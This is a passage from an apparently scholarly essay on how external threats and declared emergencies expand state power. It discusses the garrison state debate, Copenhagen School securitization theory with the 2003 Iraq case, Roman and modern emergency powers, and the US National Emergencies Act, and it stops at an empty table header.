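The historian Michael Hogan studied the same years and was less reassured. In *A Cross of Iron*, Hogan (1998) describes people on both sides of the debates who understood that a peacetime national security state was taking shape "where none had existed before". Both sides also feared that bad policies could lead to a garrison state. Hogan does not think the United States fully became one, and he accepts that things could have been much worse. But in a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes, he lists the harms: military influence in civilian affairs, an increasingly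 imperial presidency, higher taxes, deficits, and less money for housing and schools.

Hogan also saw the resistance, and in *The Time Tax*, his chapter on universal training, he judged that none of the major battles over American state-building was "more hard fought". He and Friedberg differ mainly in what they compare the outcome with. Friedberg calls the view that the Cold War produced a garrison state or national security state incomplete and disproportionate rather than wrong. He agrees that the American state was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but thinks it was much smaller than the danger could have made it, and smaller than many influential people then believed it had to be.

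Both comparisons are fair. Comparing 1950 with 1930 shows that danger increased the state's power, as Lasswell predicted, while the measures the government nearly took but didn't show that something limited the increase. However, the government's rejection of a plan to run the arms factories does not make an imperial presidency any less worrying for a citizen.

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, suggested in 1978 that the restraint had a technical cause. Friedberg quotes him as writing that nuclear technology made it possible to create "the world's most formidable military force even with a weak government". If a few thousand airmen with atomic bombs can deter an invasion, a government has less need to conscript millions or direct industry.

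Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons still left the United States a choice of strategy. Several alternatives had powerful supporters and a considerable logic, and each would have required a much stronger state. In 1945, for example, Truman told Congress that new weapons "do not eliminate the need for men", and quoted Marshall's view that atomic explosives would require the services of millions. Friedberg also replies that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and responded to them very differently, with a strongly statist programme.

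These replies show that the bomb alone did not keep the American state small, but they leave open whether the state could have stayed small without it. The Soviet comparison is also imperfect, because the Soviet state controlled the whole economy before it had a bomb. If Congress had faced an enemy that only a mass army could deter, the vote of March 1952 might have gone the other way despite anti-statist belief. Krasner's point therefore limits how far anyone can generalize from the American case to a country with a hostile army on its land border and no nuclear weapons.

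### Where the enemy is

Desch's theory, which reverses Lasswell's prediction about generals, is often useful to people who doubt the garrison state thesis. It rests on threats rather than institutions, since Desch argues that threats shape institutions, leaders and military culture. He considers civilian control firm if ministers win most of their disputes with officers. He distrusts apparent compromises because they often hide a victory for one side, and because civilians in firm control should not have to bargain.

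His four combinations of threat, with some of the twenty-three cases he studied, look like this:

| | High external threat | Low external threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Low internal threat** | Good control: United States 1948–89, Soviet Union 1955–86 | Mixed: United States after 1989, Argentina 1955–66 |
| **High internal threat** | Poor: France 1954–62, Japan 1932–45 | Worst: Argentina 1976–82, Chile 1973–78 |

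Desch's theory makes its firmest predictions when one kind of threat is high and the other low. When both are high or both are low, he gives more weight to military doctrine, meaning what an army trains for, what it uses its forces for and where. Officers who prepare to fight subversion have more reason to hold views about political parties than officers who prepare to fight a foreign army, and their training makes them better able to act on those views.

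The cases are a harder test for Lasswell than a general survey would be, because most of the countries were highly developed and had long histories of international conflict, so his thesis should work best there. But Desch has to decide how threatened each country was, and he counts perceived threats. A junta that sincerely exaggerated the danger from domestic leftists could therefore qualify as facing a high internal threat. This makes the theory more useful for explaining how officers behave than for judging whether they were right.

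A leader who calls domestic opponents agents of a foreign enemy therefore takes a risk with the army. The leader may hope for the unity that a real foreign enemy brings, but soldiers sent against these opponents have to watch political meetings, guard streets and decide which citizens are loyal. This work is internal even if the orders mention a foreign power. If officers come to believe the accusation, the country moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one. An army that has learned to judge the loyalty of politicians may eventually judge the leader's loyalty too. Andreski, whom Desch quotes, thought that using an army often against internal enemies also makes it worse at fighting wars.

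### The treatment of dissenters

Citizens can suffer badly under a government that controls its army. Desch measures civilian control by whether soldiers obey civilians, whatever the civilians order. If a president orders troops to fire on a peaceful march and the generals object but comply, civilian control counts as firm. Desch puts the Soviet Union in the same favourable group as the United States, although the Soviet government imprisoned people for their opinions throughout the period. A finding that foreign danger strengthens civilian control therefore does not show how civilians will use that control.

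Friedberg limits his evidence in a similar way, writing that he is not mainly concerned with the effects of the Cold War on American domestic politics, law, education or culture. Some admirers claim more for the book. Domin wrote in a 2002 review that the United States prevailed because its government did not infringe its citizens' "political, personal, and economic freedoms". Evidence from the five areas Friedberg studies (taxes, the draft, arms, industry and research) cannot establish this, because it shows how much the state took from the population as a whole. A government can be moderate in all five while persecuting a few thousand people.

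Persecution on that scale also costs little, because the police can keep files on a small group of unpopular dissenters without a new tax or a larger army. Tilly's bargain protected people who could together withhold something the ruler needed, such as money, credit or sons of military age, and these dissenters have little to withhold. Resistance of the sort that defeated universal training may never arise, because most voters lose nothing they notice. The federal government spied on American dissenters during the Cold War under the same divided government and suspicion of state power that Friedberg credits with holding back the garrison state.

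## Securitization: how declaring a threat suspends ordinary rules

A government that wants to keep files on citizens or hold someone without trial usually has to give a reason, and many people are reluctant to question "security". In the late 1980s Ole Wæver, a scholar at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, began to study what officials do when they use the word. Lasswell, Friedberg and Desch each started with a danger and followed its effects on the state, whereas Wæver started with the act of calling something a danger.

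### Words that do things

Wæver borrowed from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, give another of Austin's examples, a will in which someone leaves a watch to a brother. Austin called such sentences performative. They are neither true nor false, but they can misfire. A stranger who breaks a bottle against a hull has not named the ship, because the stranger lacks the authority to name it. Austin called requirements like this felicity conditions. He also separated the words from what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning or promising, and from their effect on listeners, who may feel frightened or reassured.

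In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argues that a minister who calls a strike a matter of national security is claiming "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it", rather than simply describing the strike. He wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and admitted that people in power can easily use such declarations for their own ends.

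Much of his evidence came from communist Europe, where rulers regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as potentially destabilizing. People who wanted change had to keep their demands modest enough that the authorities would not treat them as a security matter and so gain a pretext for repression.

### The model of 1998

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full model in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and scholars came to call their approach the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes the model. A securitizing actor, usually someone in authority, declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object, which is whatever the actor says must survive. The referent object is often the state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry or an animal species. The actor argues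 that ordinary procedures cannot protect the object and asks for emergency measures. This is a securitizing move, and it becomes a securitization only when the relevant audience accepts it.

In the model, survival outranks everything else. If a state ceases to exist, its tax rates and school curriculum no longer matter, so a threat to its existence seems to justify dealing with it first and by any means. The model divides issues into three groups: those the government ignores, those it handles through normal debate and budgets, and those that somebody has taken out of normal procedure by presenting them as threats to survival.

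*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) quotes a list of conditions that help a securitizing move succeed. The speaker has to follow the "grammar" of security, which means talking about survival, urgency and the need to act before anything else. The speaker's position has to carry authority with the audience. Some features of the alleged threat also make it easier or harder to believe. For instance, tanks massing at a border are easier to present as a threat to survival than a fall in exports.

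### A securitizing move in Britain, 2002–03

British prime minister Tony Blair's case for invading Iraq shows how a securitizing move can win over one audience and lose another. In September 2002 his government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons programmes, claiming that Iraq could have some chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. In March 2003 he told the House of Commons that terrorists might obtain such weapons and that this was a present danger to Britain. Blair was the securitizing actor, and Britain's safety was the main referent object. The move could have failed at this stage if he had relied instead on Saddam Hussein's cruelty to Iraqis, which was well documented but did not make delay dangerous for Britain.

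Blair had the authority of his office and access to secret intelligence. The charge against Iraq was plausible because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. But the public could not check the intelligence, and hundreds of thousands marched through London against the war in February. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) draws on a study by Paul Roe, who found that Blair never won the public's moral support but did secure Parliament's formal agreement. On 18 March the Commons voted 396 to 217 against an amendment saying the case for war was not yet established, then backed the government by 412 to 149.

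Other people could have stopped him too. Robin Cook, a senior minister, resigned the day before the vote, but few colleagues followed. The head of the armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, demanded an assurance that the war would be lawful, and the government gave him one. British troops then joined the invasion without a new resolution from the United Nations Security Council. This was the break with ordinary rules, because states may normally use force only in self-defence or with the Council's authority. The government justified the invasion with a disputed reading of older resolutions.

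Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of the weapons. The securitization still counts as successful in the Copenhagen model, where success means that the audience accepted the claim, whether or not the measure removed a threat.

### Who has to agree

The 1998 book describes the audience only as the people whom the speaker tries to convince. Adam Côté called such listeners "agents without agency" in the title of a 2016 article, and Wæver himself accepted that "audience" needed a better definition. Thierry Balzacq had argued in 2005 that listeners take an active part, and that the result depends on their circumstances and on the speaker's power over them. He, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers somebody to act. In Britain this was the House of Commons, mainly for political reasons. The government could legally have gone to war without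 a vote, but Blair would have found that very hard to do against his own party.

Stritzel sees a more basic problem, arguing that the 1998 book contains almost two separate theories. In some passages, saying "security" is itself the act, as with naming a ship. In others, sometimes on the same page, the speaker and the audience negotiate a shared view of the threat. Stritzel prefers the theory about negotiation, in which speakers draw their power from their position and from what people already believe. Vuori defends Wæver's emphasis on the act. He argues that a researcher can study how declaring a threat changes its political setting without giving up the idea of a speech act, and that this keeps responsibility on the people who declare the threat.

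Stritzel also asks what happens when the speaker is a dictator, since agreement under threat of prison is hardly agreement. Wæver's account of 1989 suggests an answer. The communist governments had long lacked popular legitimacy, but in earlier crises a new leader would call for order and the party elite would obey. In 1989 no one wanted to make that call. Wæver described this as a failed security speech act, caused by a collapse of belief inside the ruling group. A dictator's audience, then, may be the small number of people who run the party, the army and the police. Wæver admitted that the collapse had surprised him, so the theory helped him explain it only after the event.

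### Whether rules have to break

Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, would drop the requirement that an audience approve. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that security is whatever political actors make of it, but in their account only scholars could decide which cases count. Floyd thinks scholars should follow the practice of officials. In her version a securitization succeeds if someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or a subordinate then changes what they do, and the person who identified the threat uses it to justify the change.

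The Iraq case easily meets Floyd's test. So would a president's closure of an unfriendly newspaper on the grounds of foreign sabotage, because the test depends on the justification the president offers. It is simpler to apply than the original, but it treats a leader who won a vote the same as one who never held a vote. Understanding how checks on force give way requires knowing who agreed and who could have refused.

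Floyd has a stronger case on emergency measures. She points out that the 1998 book is inconsistent about them. One passage defines securitization by an existential threat, emergency action and the breaking of rules, while another requires only that the argument win enough support to make such measures possible. She also observes that liberal democracies now rarely suspend the law. Instead they pass new laws, grant new powers or apply existing emergency powers to new problems, all of which she counts as exceptional. Other scholars draw the line elsewhere. Mark Salter requires that the executive gain new powers, while Roe argues that rushing a bill through the legislature can itself be extraordinary. Roe's point is useful because a parliament that gets one day to read a bill loses most of its chance to object, even though it keeps its formal role.

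Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, who both studied migration, put more weight on the routine work of police forces, border agencies and officials than on speeches. Baele and Thomson list examples of this routine work, including border fences, new specialist agencies, and links between security databases and databases kept for other purposes. If an immigration office starts checking every asylum applicant against police files, it treats each one as a possible suspect even though no minister has declared an emergency, and the public may come to see asylum seekers the same way.

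Wæver replied to Huysmans by asking how he knows that these routines are security at all, if we recognize security by the claim to exceptional measures. This is a fair challenge to anyone who would extend the concept without limit. But Bigo and Huysmans describe something that matters whatever it is called. In Lasswell's 1950 essay, police and military advisers slowly gain influence through an unending crisis. This process is much closer to what Bigo and Huysmans describe than to Wæver's account, and a researcher who looked only for dramatic declarations would probably miss it.

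### People who cannot safely speak

Lene Hansen, who also works in the Copenhagen tradition, pointed out in 2000 that a theory built on speech overlooks people for whom speaking is dangerous. Her main example was honour killing, the murder of a woman by relatives who think she has shamed the family. A woman who says publicly that she is in danger may provoke the attack. If she stays silent, there is no securitizing move, and a researcher using the model would find nothing to study. The same problem arises when the danger comes from the state, since the victim of a violent police unit may have nobody to tell except the police.

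Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2019) made a harsher criticism in *Is securitization theory racist?*, arguing that racist thought is part of the theory's foundations. In their reading, the theory's "normal politics" means reasoned, civilized dialogue, with Europe as its highest example and Africa as the disorder to which securitization threatens to return people. They argued that this picture hides Europe's colonial violence and the racial violence of ordinary liberal politics.

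In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility* (2020), Wæver and Buzan first objected to their critics' evidence. Two of the longest quotations came from a passage of the 1998 book that constructs an opponent's position in order to reject it, and another was an epigraph Wæver had taken from a different scholar, Marina Sbisà. The journal later published a correction, though the pair say it fixed only one of the two places where the critics had credited Sbisà's words to Wæver. Wæver and Buzan also argued that "normal" means whatever the rules were, in any kind of society, before somebody claimed an exception, and that the theory grew out of worry about Europe, including hostility to migrants there. They conceded that one discussion of Africa might contain stereotyping, but said this would embarrass them without damaging the theory.

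The dispute spread beyond the journal. The University Post's *Hundreds of scientists accuse Ole Wæver of bullying campaign* reported on open letters from researchers who saw the reply as an attack on the two critics. Wæver said the letters were full of misunderstandings. In *Racism! What do you mean?*, Coleman argued that racism and colonialism lie deeper in security studies than the dispute had recognized.

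Wæver and Buzan have the stronger case on the quotations, and the 1998 text does contain their definition of "normal". But that definition does not answer all of the criticism. If normal politics is whatever already happens, a police force that routinely beats members of a minority is acting normally, and no one needs a securitizing move to permit it. The 1998 book acknowledges that where violating rights is the rule, rulers do not need security arguments to justify it. The theory is therefore best at explaining how people lose protections they once had, and much less useful for understanding the treatment of people who never had them.

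### Returning an issue to ordinary politics

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred the reverse process, which they called desecuritization, in which an issue returns from emergency handling to normal bargaining. Wæver and Buzan explain that treating an issue as a security matter tends to narrow the choices people consider, silence dissent and strengthen a small elite. They accept that a particular danger may still justify these effects. Some critics think climate change is such a case, because only the urgency of a security threat would mobilize enough resources. Wæver has doubted the value of the label "security" for the environment, partly because it suggests an enemy with hostile intentions and a state that will provide the defence.

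A government cannot desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps people talking about threats. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) makes this point and traces the idea to the easing of tension between East and West during the Cold War. Willy Brandt's West German government accepted the existing borders and regimes in order to change them later. This removed some of the threats to the Eastern governments, and with them some of their excuses for repression. Wæver thinks this softened the regimes and helped make 1989 possible, though he does not claim that it caused their fall.

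Hansen sorts desecuritization into four types, some more welcome than others. In "change through stabilization", as in Brandt's policy, people stop using the language of security although the larger conflict remains. In "rearticulation", they resolve the original danger and then deal with the issue politically. In "replacement", one threat leaves the agenda while another takes its place, so officials may use the emergency powers against the new one. In "silencing", officials drop an issue and abandon the vulnerable people it affects. According to research Hansen cites, women who fought in Sierra Leone's war did not get the funding and attention that male ex-fighters received afterward.

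### Real threats and pretexts

Wæver treated declaring a threat as a performative, which is neither true nor false, so he could set aside the question of whether the threat exists. A securitizing move can work the same way whether the enemy is real or invented. Lasswell could not set that question aside, because his argument starts with bombers that can reach the factories. He also expected power to go to soldiers and police, while in the Copenhagen model it goes to whoever has the standing to speak about security, who may be a civilian with little interest in the generals' views.

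This makes the theory good at describing how a pretext works. A researcher can trace a claimed danger from the speech to the audience and identify which rule was suspended, and experiments can test whether such speeches change people's minds. But an honest minister and a cynical one may use the same words, persuade the same parliament and receive the same powers, so a researcher needs evidence of motive from outside the theory to tell them apart.

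Writers who use the theory do not always keep to this limit. Critical Legal Thinking notes that road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have used terrorism to justify suspending civil rights. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on the actual size of the two dangers, which the theory does not measure. Ian Loader, a criminologist, writes that scholars of securitization and scholars of "moral panics", his field's term for exaggerated public alarm about some group, both tend to imply that a reaction is out of proportion without showing it.

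Loader was commenting on Floyd's book *The Morality of Security* (2019), in which she tries to say when securitization is justified. In the symposium on the book, *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), Floyd sets out conditions modelled on the just war tradition, the centuries-old body of thought about when and how states may fight.

| Stage | Condition | What Floyd requires |
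|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective threat to survival or essential character, with a high enough probability |
| | Just referent | The thing under threat serves basic human needs |
| | Right intention | The actor sincerely means to protect it |
| | Proportionality | The expected good outweighs the expected harm |
| | Chance of success | Better prospects than less harmful alternatives |
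| Conduct | Proportionality | Appropriate measures that address only this threat |
| | Necessity | Effective measures that risk the least overall harm |
| | Discrimination | Respect for certain human rights |
| Ending | Timing | An end once the threat has gone, or at once if the securitization was unjust |
| | Action | Ideally a public announcement, and an immediate stop to the measures |
| | Long-term aim | Steps to prevent a relapse |

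Floyd's requirement of an objective threat brings back the question Wæver had set aside, whether the threat is real, and her requirement of sincerity rules out pretexts. Among states, only democracies meet her standard for the referent, the thing to be protected, because she thinks only they protect their citizens' need for autonomy. A dictatorship facing invasion could not justify emergency measures by the need to save its regime, but its people would still count as worth protecting.

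Iraq shows how hard these conditions are to apply when they are most needed. The weapons were missing, so the threat Blair described did not exist and the case fails on just reason. But most members of Parliament could not have known this in March 2003, because the evidence was secret. They could more easily have asked whether further weapons inspections were a less harmful alternative.

Meeting Floyd's conditions permits a government to securitize but does not oblige it to. She leaves out the just-war condition of last resort because she thinks it determines when securitizing becomes a duty, which is once ordinary politics has failed to deal with the threat. She also drops the requirement of legitimate authority, since groups other than states can securitize and she thinks her other conditions already exclude self-serving actors. Ending a securitization is always a duty once the threat has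 passed. She hopes the public will use the conditions to hold officials to account, but people outside the government would then have to judge whether a danger is over, usually with less information than the officials who want to keep their powers.

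## The case for concentrated emergency power, and the worry that it stays

The Roman Republic tried to keep emergency power temporary by setting its deadline in advance. Two elected consuls normally shared command, and each could block the other. When a war or a crisis in the city seemed too much for them, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator, who commanded everyone, including the consuls, but only for a particular task. He had to resign as soon as he finished it, and within six months at most, about the length of a campaigning season. In the best-known story, from 458 BC, Cincinnatus left his farm, rescued a trapped army and gave up the office after about two weeks.

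Romans named dozens of dictators over some three centuries, and none of them used the office to overthrow the Republic. Defenders of emergency power like the example because the dictator was chosen by someone else and everyone knew when his power would end.

The Roman dictatorship was also useful against citizens. According to the Roman historian Livy, the plebeians, or ordinary citizens, refused to enlist for a war in 494 BC because creditors were enslaving them for debt. The Senate turned to a dictator partly because citizens could appeal against a consul's punishments but not a dictator's. Manius Valerius, a popular man, got the post. He raised the army and won, then asked the Senate for debt relief and resigned when it refused. Livy was writing more than four centuries later and may have had the details wrong, but he clearly saw the dictatorship as a way to discipline Romans as well as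 to fight their enemies.

The six-month limit failed once generals had armies more loyal to them than to the Senate. In 82 BC Sulla, who had taken Rome by force, obtained a dictatorship with no time limit and published lists of opponents whom anyone could kill. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

### Hamilton on danger and speed

Hamilton cited the Roman dictators in *Federalist* 70 (1788), his argument for a single president instead of an executive council. He wrote that one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and that an energetic executive is essential to protect the community against foreign attack. He thought delay was dangerous in a wartime commander, though he accepted it in a legislature, where disagreement improves the laws. He also argued that a single president is easier to hold responsible, since the members of a council can blame one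 another. He expected elections and the threat of impeachment to keep the president answerable.

Hamilton's earlier essay, *Federalist* 8 (1787), is closer to a warning. He called safety from external danger "the most powerful director of national conduct" and predicted that even people who love liberty will give it up if they are alarmed for long enough. Constant danger, he argued, makes the soldier more important and the citizen less so, until "the military state becomes elevated above the civil". Lasswell reached much the same conclusion in 1941. Hamilton's remedy was to reduce the danger by keeping the American states in one union so that they would not arm against each other.

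Defenders of emergency power can still draw an argument from this essay. If frightened people will trade liberty for safety, a constitution that cannot protect them will not last, so it is better to give the government strong powers by law than to wait for someone to seize them.

### Rossiter's conditions

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter developed that argument in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), a study of emergency government in Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He thought democracies had built their institutions for peacetime and would have to concentrate power for a while to survive a great crisis. He was willing to accept what he called "the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". Britain and the United States had just concentrated power and won a world war. The United States had held its elections on schedule, and Britain had kept Parliament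 sitting throughout, though it put off its general election until 1945.

Rossiter attached eleven conditions to emergency power. The emergency regime must be necessary to save the constitutional order, and the people who will hold the power must not decide when it starts or ends. The government must provide at the outset for ending the regime. Officials must act under law, restrict rights no more than the crisis requires, and answer for what they did. Their measures must not be permanent, and afterwards the country must return as completely as possible to its earlier condition.

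Rossiter's German case shows how hard these conditions are to enforce. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree in an emergency. The constitution rightly gave the Reichstag, the parliament, the power to revoke any decree, but it also let the president dissolve the Reichstag. When the Reichstag revoked a decree in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it, and his government issued a revised version of the decree. In February 1933, after a fire in the Reichstag building that the new Hitler government blamed on a communist plot, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

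### Why courts might defer

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, defended concentrated power without Rossiter's list of conditions. They wrote during the legal disputes that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. On their "accommodation" view, power should move in an emergency from the states to the federal government, and from Congress and the courts to the president, and judges should relax constitutional rights so the executive can act forcefully. They admit that the executive may misuse this power for political gain, but think the security gains justify the risk.

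The opposing "strict enforcement" view holds that the rules should stay the same in an emergency. Its supporters point out that judges already weigh the government's reasons when they decide whether it may limit a right, so an emergency can change the result of a case without changing the test. In practice the two camps disagree about how much judges should defer to the executive.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Posner and Vermeule explained why they would defer so much to the executive. They treat liberty and security as two goods that a competent government trades against each other. Such a government has already taken every step that makes people safer without reducing their liberty, so any further gain in security must reduce it. As the danger grows, they argue, added security is worth more, and it makes sense to give up more liberty for it. The executive has the intelligence reports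 and can act at once, while a judge hears the case months later and knows less. They conclude that judges who overrule the executive will often make the balance worse.

One objection is that some people may gain the security while others lose the liberty. A majority can vote to detain a minority and feel safer without giving up any of its own liberty. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, reply that majorities are no more likely to do this in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts are worse placed to correct them. Even if both points are true, they do not help the minority, and a mistaken detention or shooting is harder to repair than a mistake about taxes.

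The trade-off also assumes that the measure increases security. A president who closes a hostile newspaper on the pretext of sabotage reduces liberty and makes nobody safer, and a judge who defers to the executive will not discover this. The executive's superior information can also be wrong, as it was in 2003, when members of Parliament deferred to secret intelligence in the vote on Iraq. The need for speed is a strong reason to let the executive act first, but not to prevent judges from reviewing the measure two years later.

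### Higgs and the ratchet

The argument for temporary power fails if the power is not temporary. Tilly observed that taxes and debt seldom fell all the way back after Europe's wars, and the economic historian Robert Higgs turned this ratchet effect into a model of American government. He divided each crisis into five stages, which the Second World War illustrates:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal rate.
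2. It expands suddenly. Congress began a draft in 1940, and federal officials were soon fixing prices and allocating steel.
3. It stays at the new level while the crisis lasts.
4. It retreats. Most price controls had gone by 1947.
5. It returns to normal growth, but from a higher level. Employers still deduct income tax from wages, as Congress first required in 1943.

Higgs accepted that government shrinks after a crisis and that it would have grown without one. He claimed that it still ends up larger than its earlier growth would have made it. A large postwar government therefore doesn't support his claim without an estimate of how large it would have been in peace, which nobody can observe.

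Higgs cared more about authority than about spending. A government that hires more soldiers at market wages spends more but gains no new power over anyone, while a government that conscripts them does. He thought officials in a crisis prefer commands because commands hide costs that a tax bill would show, such as the wages a conscript loses, which no public account records. Citizens who want quick action also tolerate less debate. Agencies and legal precedents then survive the crisis, but he thought it mattered more that living through a crisis changes people's ideas about what a government may do. The Independent Institute's summary of *Crisis and Leviathan*, the 1987 book in which he set out the theory, describes these crises as wearing down the traditional barriers to government growth.

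In one of his American episodes, a wartime power aimed at foreigners was later used on citizens. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president control foreign exchange and gold during the war with Germany but exempted purely domestic transactions. In March 1933, during a run on the banks, President Franklin Roosevelt cited the act to close every bank in the country. Congress approved the closure three days later and extended the power to peacetime emergencies. The closure helped stop the panic, so the episode shows that a war power can be extended to new targets, but not that the result was bad.

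### How emergency rules enter ordinary law

The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in 2003 that emergency rule does not stay separate from normal rule. Governments defend harsh measures by promising to use them only against a particular enemy for a limited time, but the measures spread and people get used to them. For example, in 1988 the British government changed the law of evidence in Northern Ireland, where it was fighting armed groups, to let courts draw conclusions from a suspect's silence. In 1994 Parliament applied a similar rule to ordinary suspects in England and Wales. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in 1974, Parliament also passed a "temporary" terrorism law, which it kept renewing or replacing until it passed a permanent one in 2000.

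Gross proposed that officials who believe they must break the law to prevent a disaster should do so openly, then ask the public to approve or punish them. Judges would then not need to stretch the law to cover what the officials did. The proposal depends on officials confessing and on the public being calm enough to judge them. A government that expects forgiveness may also break the law too readily.

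Bradley (2013), in the *Duke Law Journal Online*, describes the same danger to precedent, that rulings made in an emergency may distort the law in normal times. When the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944, Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that the ruling's principle now "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who claims an urgent need. The government closed the last camp in 1946, and Congress apologized in 1988, but the precedent stood until the Court disowned it in 2018.

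### The reply to the ratchet

Posner and Vermeule answer that supporters of the ratchet theory have not identified a mechanism that lets executive power rise in a crisis and then keeps it from falling. The theory also assumes that citizens do not learn, because people who knew that each grant of emergency power was permanent would grant less. Posner and Vermeule think new technology and a changing population explain the growth of the presidency better than a series of emergencies does, and they point out that individual rights may have grown too. In *Emergencies and political change*, they add that a crisis can do good by freeing a country from an arrangement that had stopped working.

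The wartime camps and price controls both ended, which is a strong reply to anyone who believes that every emergency leaves the executive stronger. Higgs offers a mechanism, the change in people's beliefs, but it is hard to measure. If voters prefer the larger government afterwards, he needs a further argument that they are worse off. A narrower version of the ratchet is easier to defend because it requires only a rule that makes a power easier to start than to stop.

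To decide the matter, it would help to know whether emergency powers lapse without similar ones replacing them, and whether officials use them against people or problems unconnected with the original danger. A power that stays on the books unused has done less harm than one that ended on time after officials had used it against the opposition. Researchers have compared many countries statistically, and the United States provides a case in which Congress passed a law specifically to make emergencies end.

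### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a state of emergency since Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933. Three later declarations, for the Korean War, a postal strike and a trade deficit, were also still in force. Together the four declarations gave the president access to some 470 special legal provisions. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers based on the old declarations, effective in 1978, and set rules for new declarations. The president had to declare an emergency publicly, name the laws he meant to use and report the spending. The emergency would lapse after a year unless he renewed it. Congress could end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses but not the president's signature.

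Diamond's *One Emergency After Another* (2026) explains that Congress lost this main check in 1983, when the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that resolutions of this kind were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, majorities in both houses voted in 2019 to end President Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override the veto. This is the kind of mechanism that Posner and Vermeule found missing. A president can start an emergency alone, and unless he wants to end it, just over one-third of either house can keep it going.

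The annual deadline has not ended these emergencies either, because presidents renew them with a short notice. In 2024 the president renewed the emergency declared after the 2001 attacks because "the terrorist threat continues", according to the notice reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. The constitutional lawyer Michael McConnell writes in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that these extraordinary powers have become ordinary. President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest surviving emergency in November 1979, when Iran was holding American hostages. Iran freed them in 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. As Little (2025) notes, the country has therefore been in a continuous state of emergency since 1979.

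The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* allows a rough test of the ratchet. Of the first 89 declarations on the list, which is current to June 2026, 45 were clearly in force, 33 had ended, and 11 had an unclear status, mostly because nobody formally ended or renewed them. The preamble gives the number in force as 48. Many emergencies do end. Those over South Africa and Nicaragua lasted five or six years, and one after Hurricane Katrina lasted two months. But in at least five of the 33 cases, the president ended one emergency only after declaring another on the same subject, and the list records just one that Congress ended, the Covid emergency, in 2023. A 1995 Iran emergency lapsed by accident for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but the government carried on with it.

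Most of these emergencies should not alarm a reader of Lasswell. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president freeze foreign assets and block trade, and they mainly impose sanctions on foreign governments, arms dealers and drug traffickers. Presidents' use of emergency powers for other purposes is more worrying. Trump used the 1977 act to put tariffs on imports from around the world, until the Supreme Court stopped him in February 2026. President Joe Biden used the Covid emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt, which the Court also blocked.

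Diamond's main example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office in 2025. He cited insufficient energy as the danger, and agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration obstructed wind power. Diamond works for an environmental law centre and is hardly neutral, but a government short of electricity would have little reason to block new sources of it. Judges find such cases difficult because they often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question, and because nearly a hundred legal provisions require only the president's declaration, which leaves courts no further condition to check.

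### Making silence end an emergency

In 2004 the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a rule that would make emergency powers harder to renew over time. He worried that a series of terrorist attacks would produce a series of repressive laws, each harsher than the one before. Under his plan the president could act alone for a week or two after a major attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, but the next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70, and every later one 80, so that eventually just over a fifth of the members could block further extensions. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 per cent for later ones.

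Ackerman's plan is meant to give the opposition a veto, but a small party could use that veto to extract favours during a real war. A government can also avoid the plan's requirement of rising majorities by passing a permanent law with an ordinary majority. Floyd has observed that liberal democracies now usually respond to danger this way.

In 2026, the American law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed simpler limits on emergency powers, including short expiry dates, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Somin complains in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) that presidents treat powers meant for sudden crises as "blank checks". The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill with similar aims, would end an emergency after 30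 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it, and would require a new approval every year. If Congress did not approve, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances during that term.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | When it ends if nobody acts | What an extension needs |
|---|---|---|---|
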